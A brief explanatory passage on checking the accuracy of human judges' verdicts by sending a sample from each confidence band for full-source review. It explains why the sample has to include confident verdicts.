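An organiser can apply the same method to human verdicts by sending a sample from each confidence band to someone who reads the full source. This takes more work per case than seeding, because someone has to work out each answer, but it measures accuracy on the operation's real questions. The sample has to include confident verdicts, because checking only the doubtful ones would make the judges look less accurate than they are and would miss the mistakes they were sure about.
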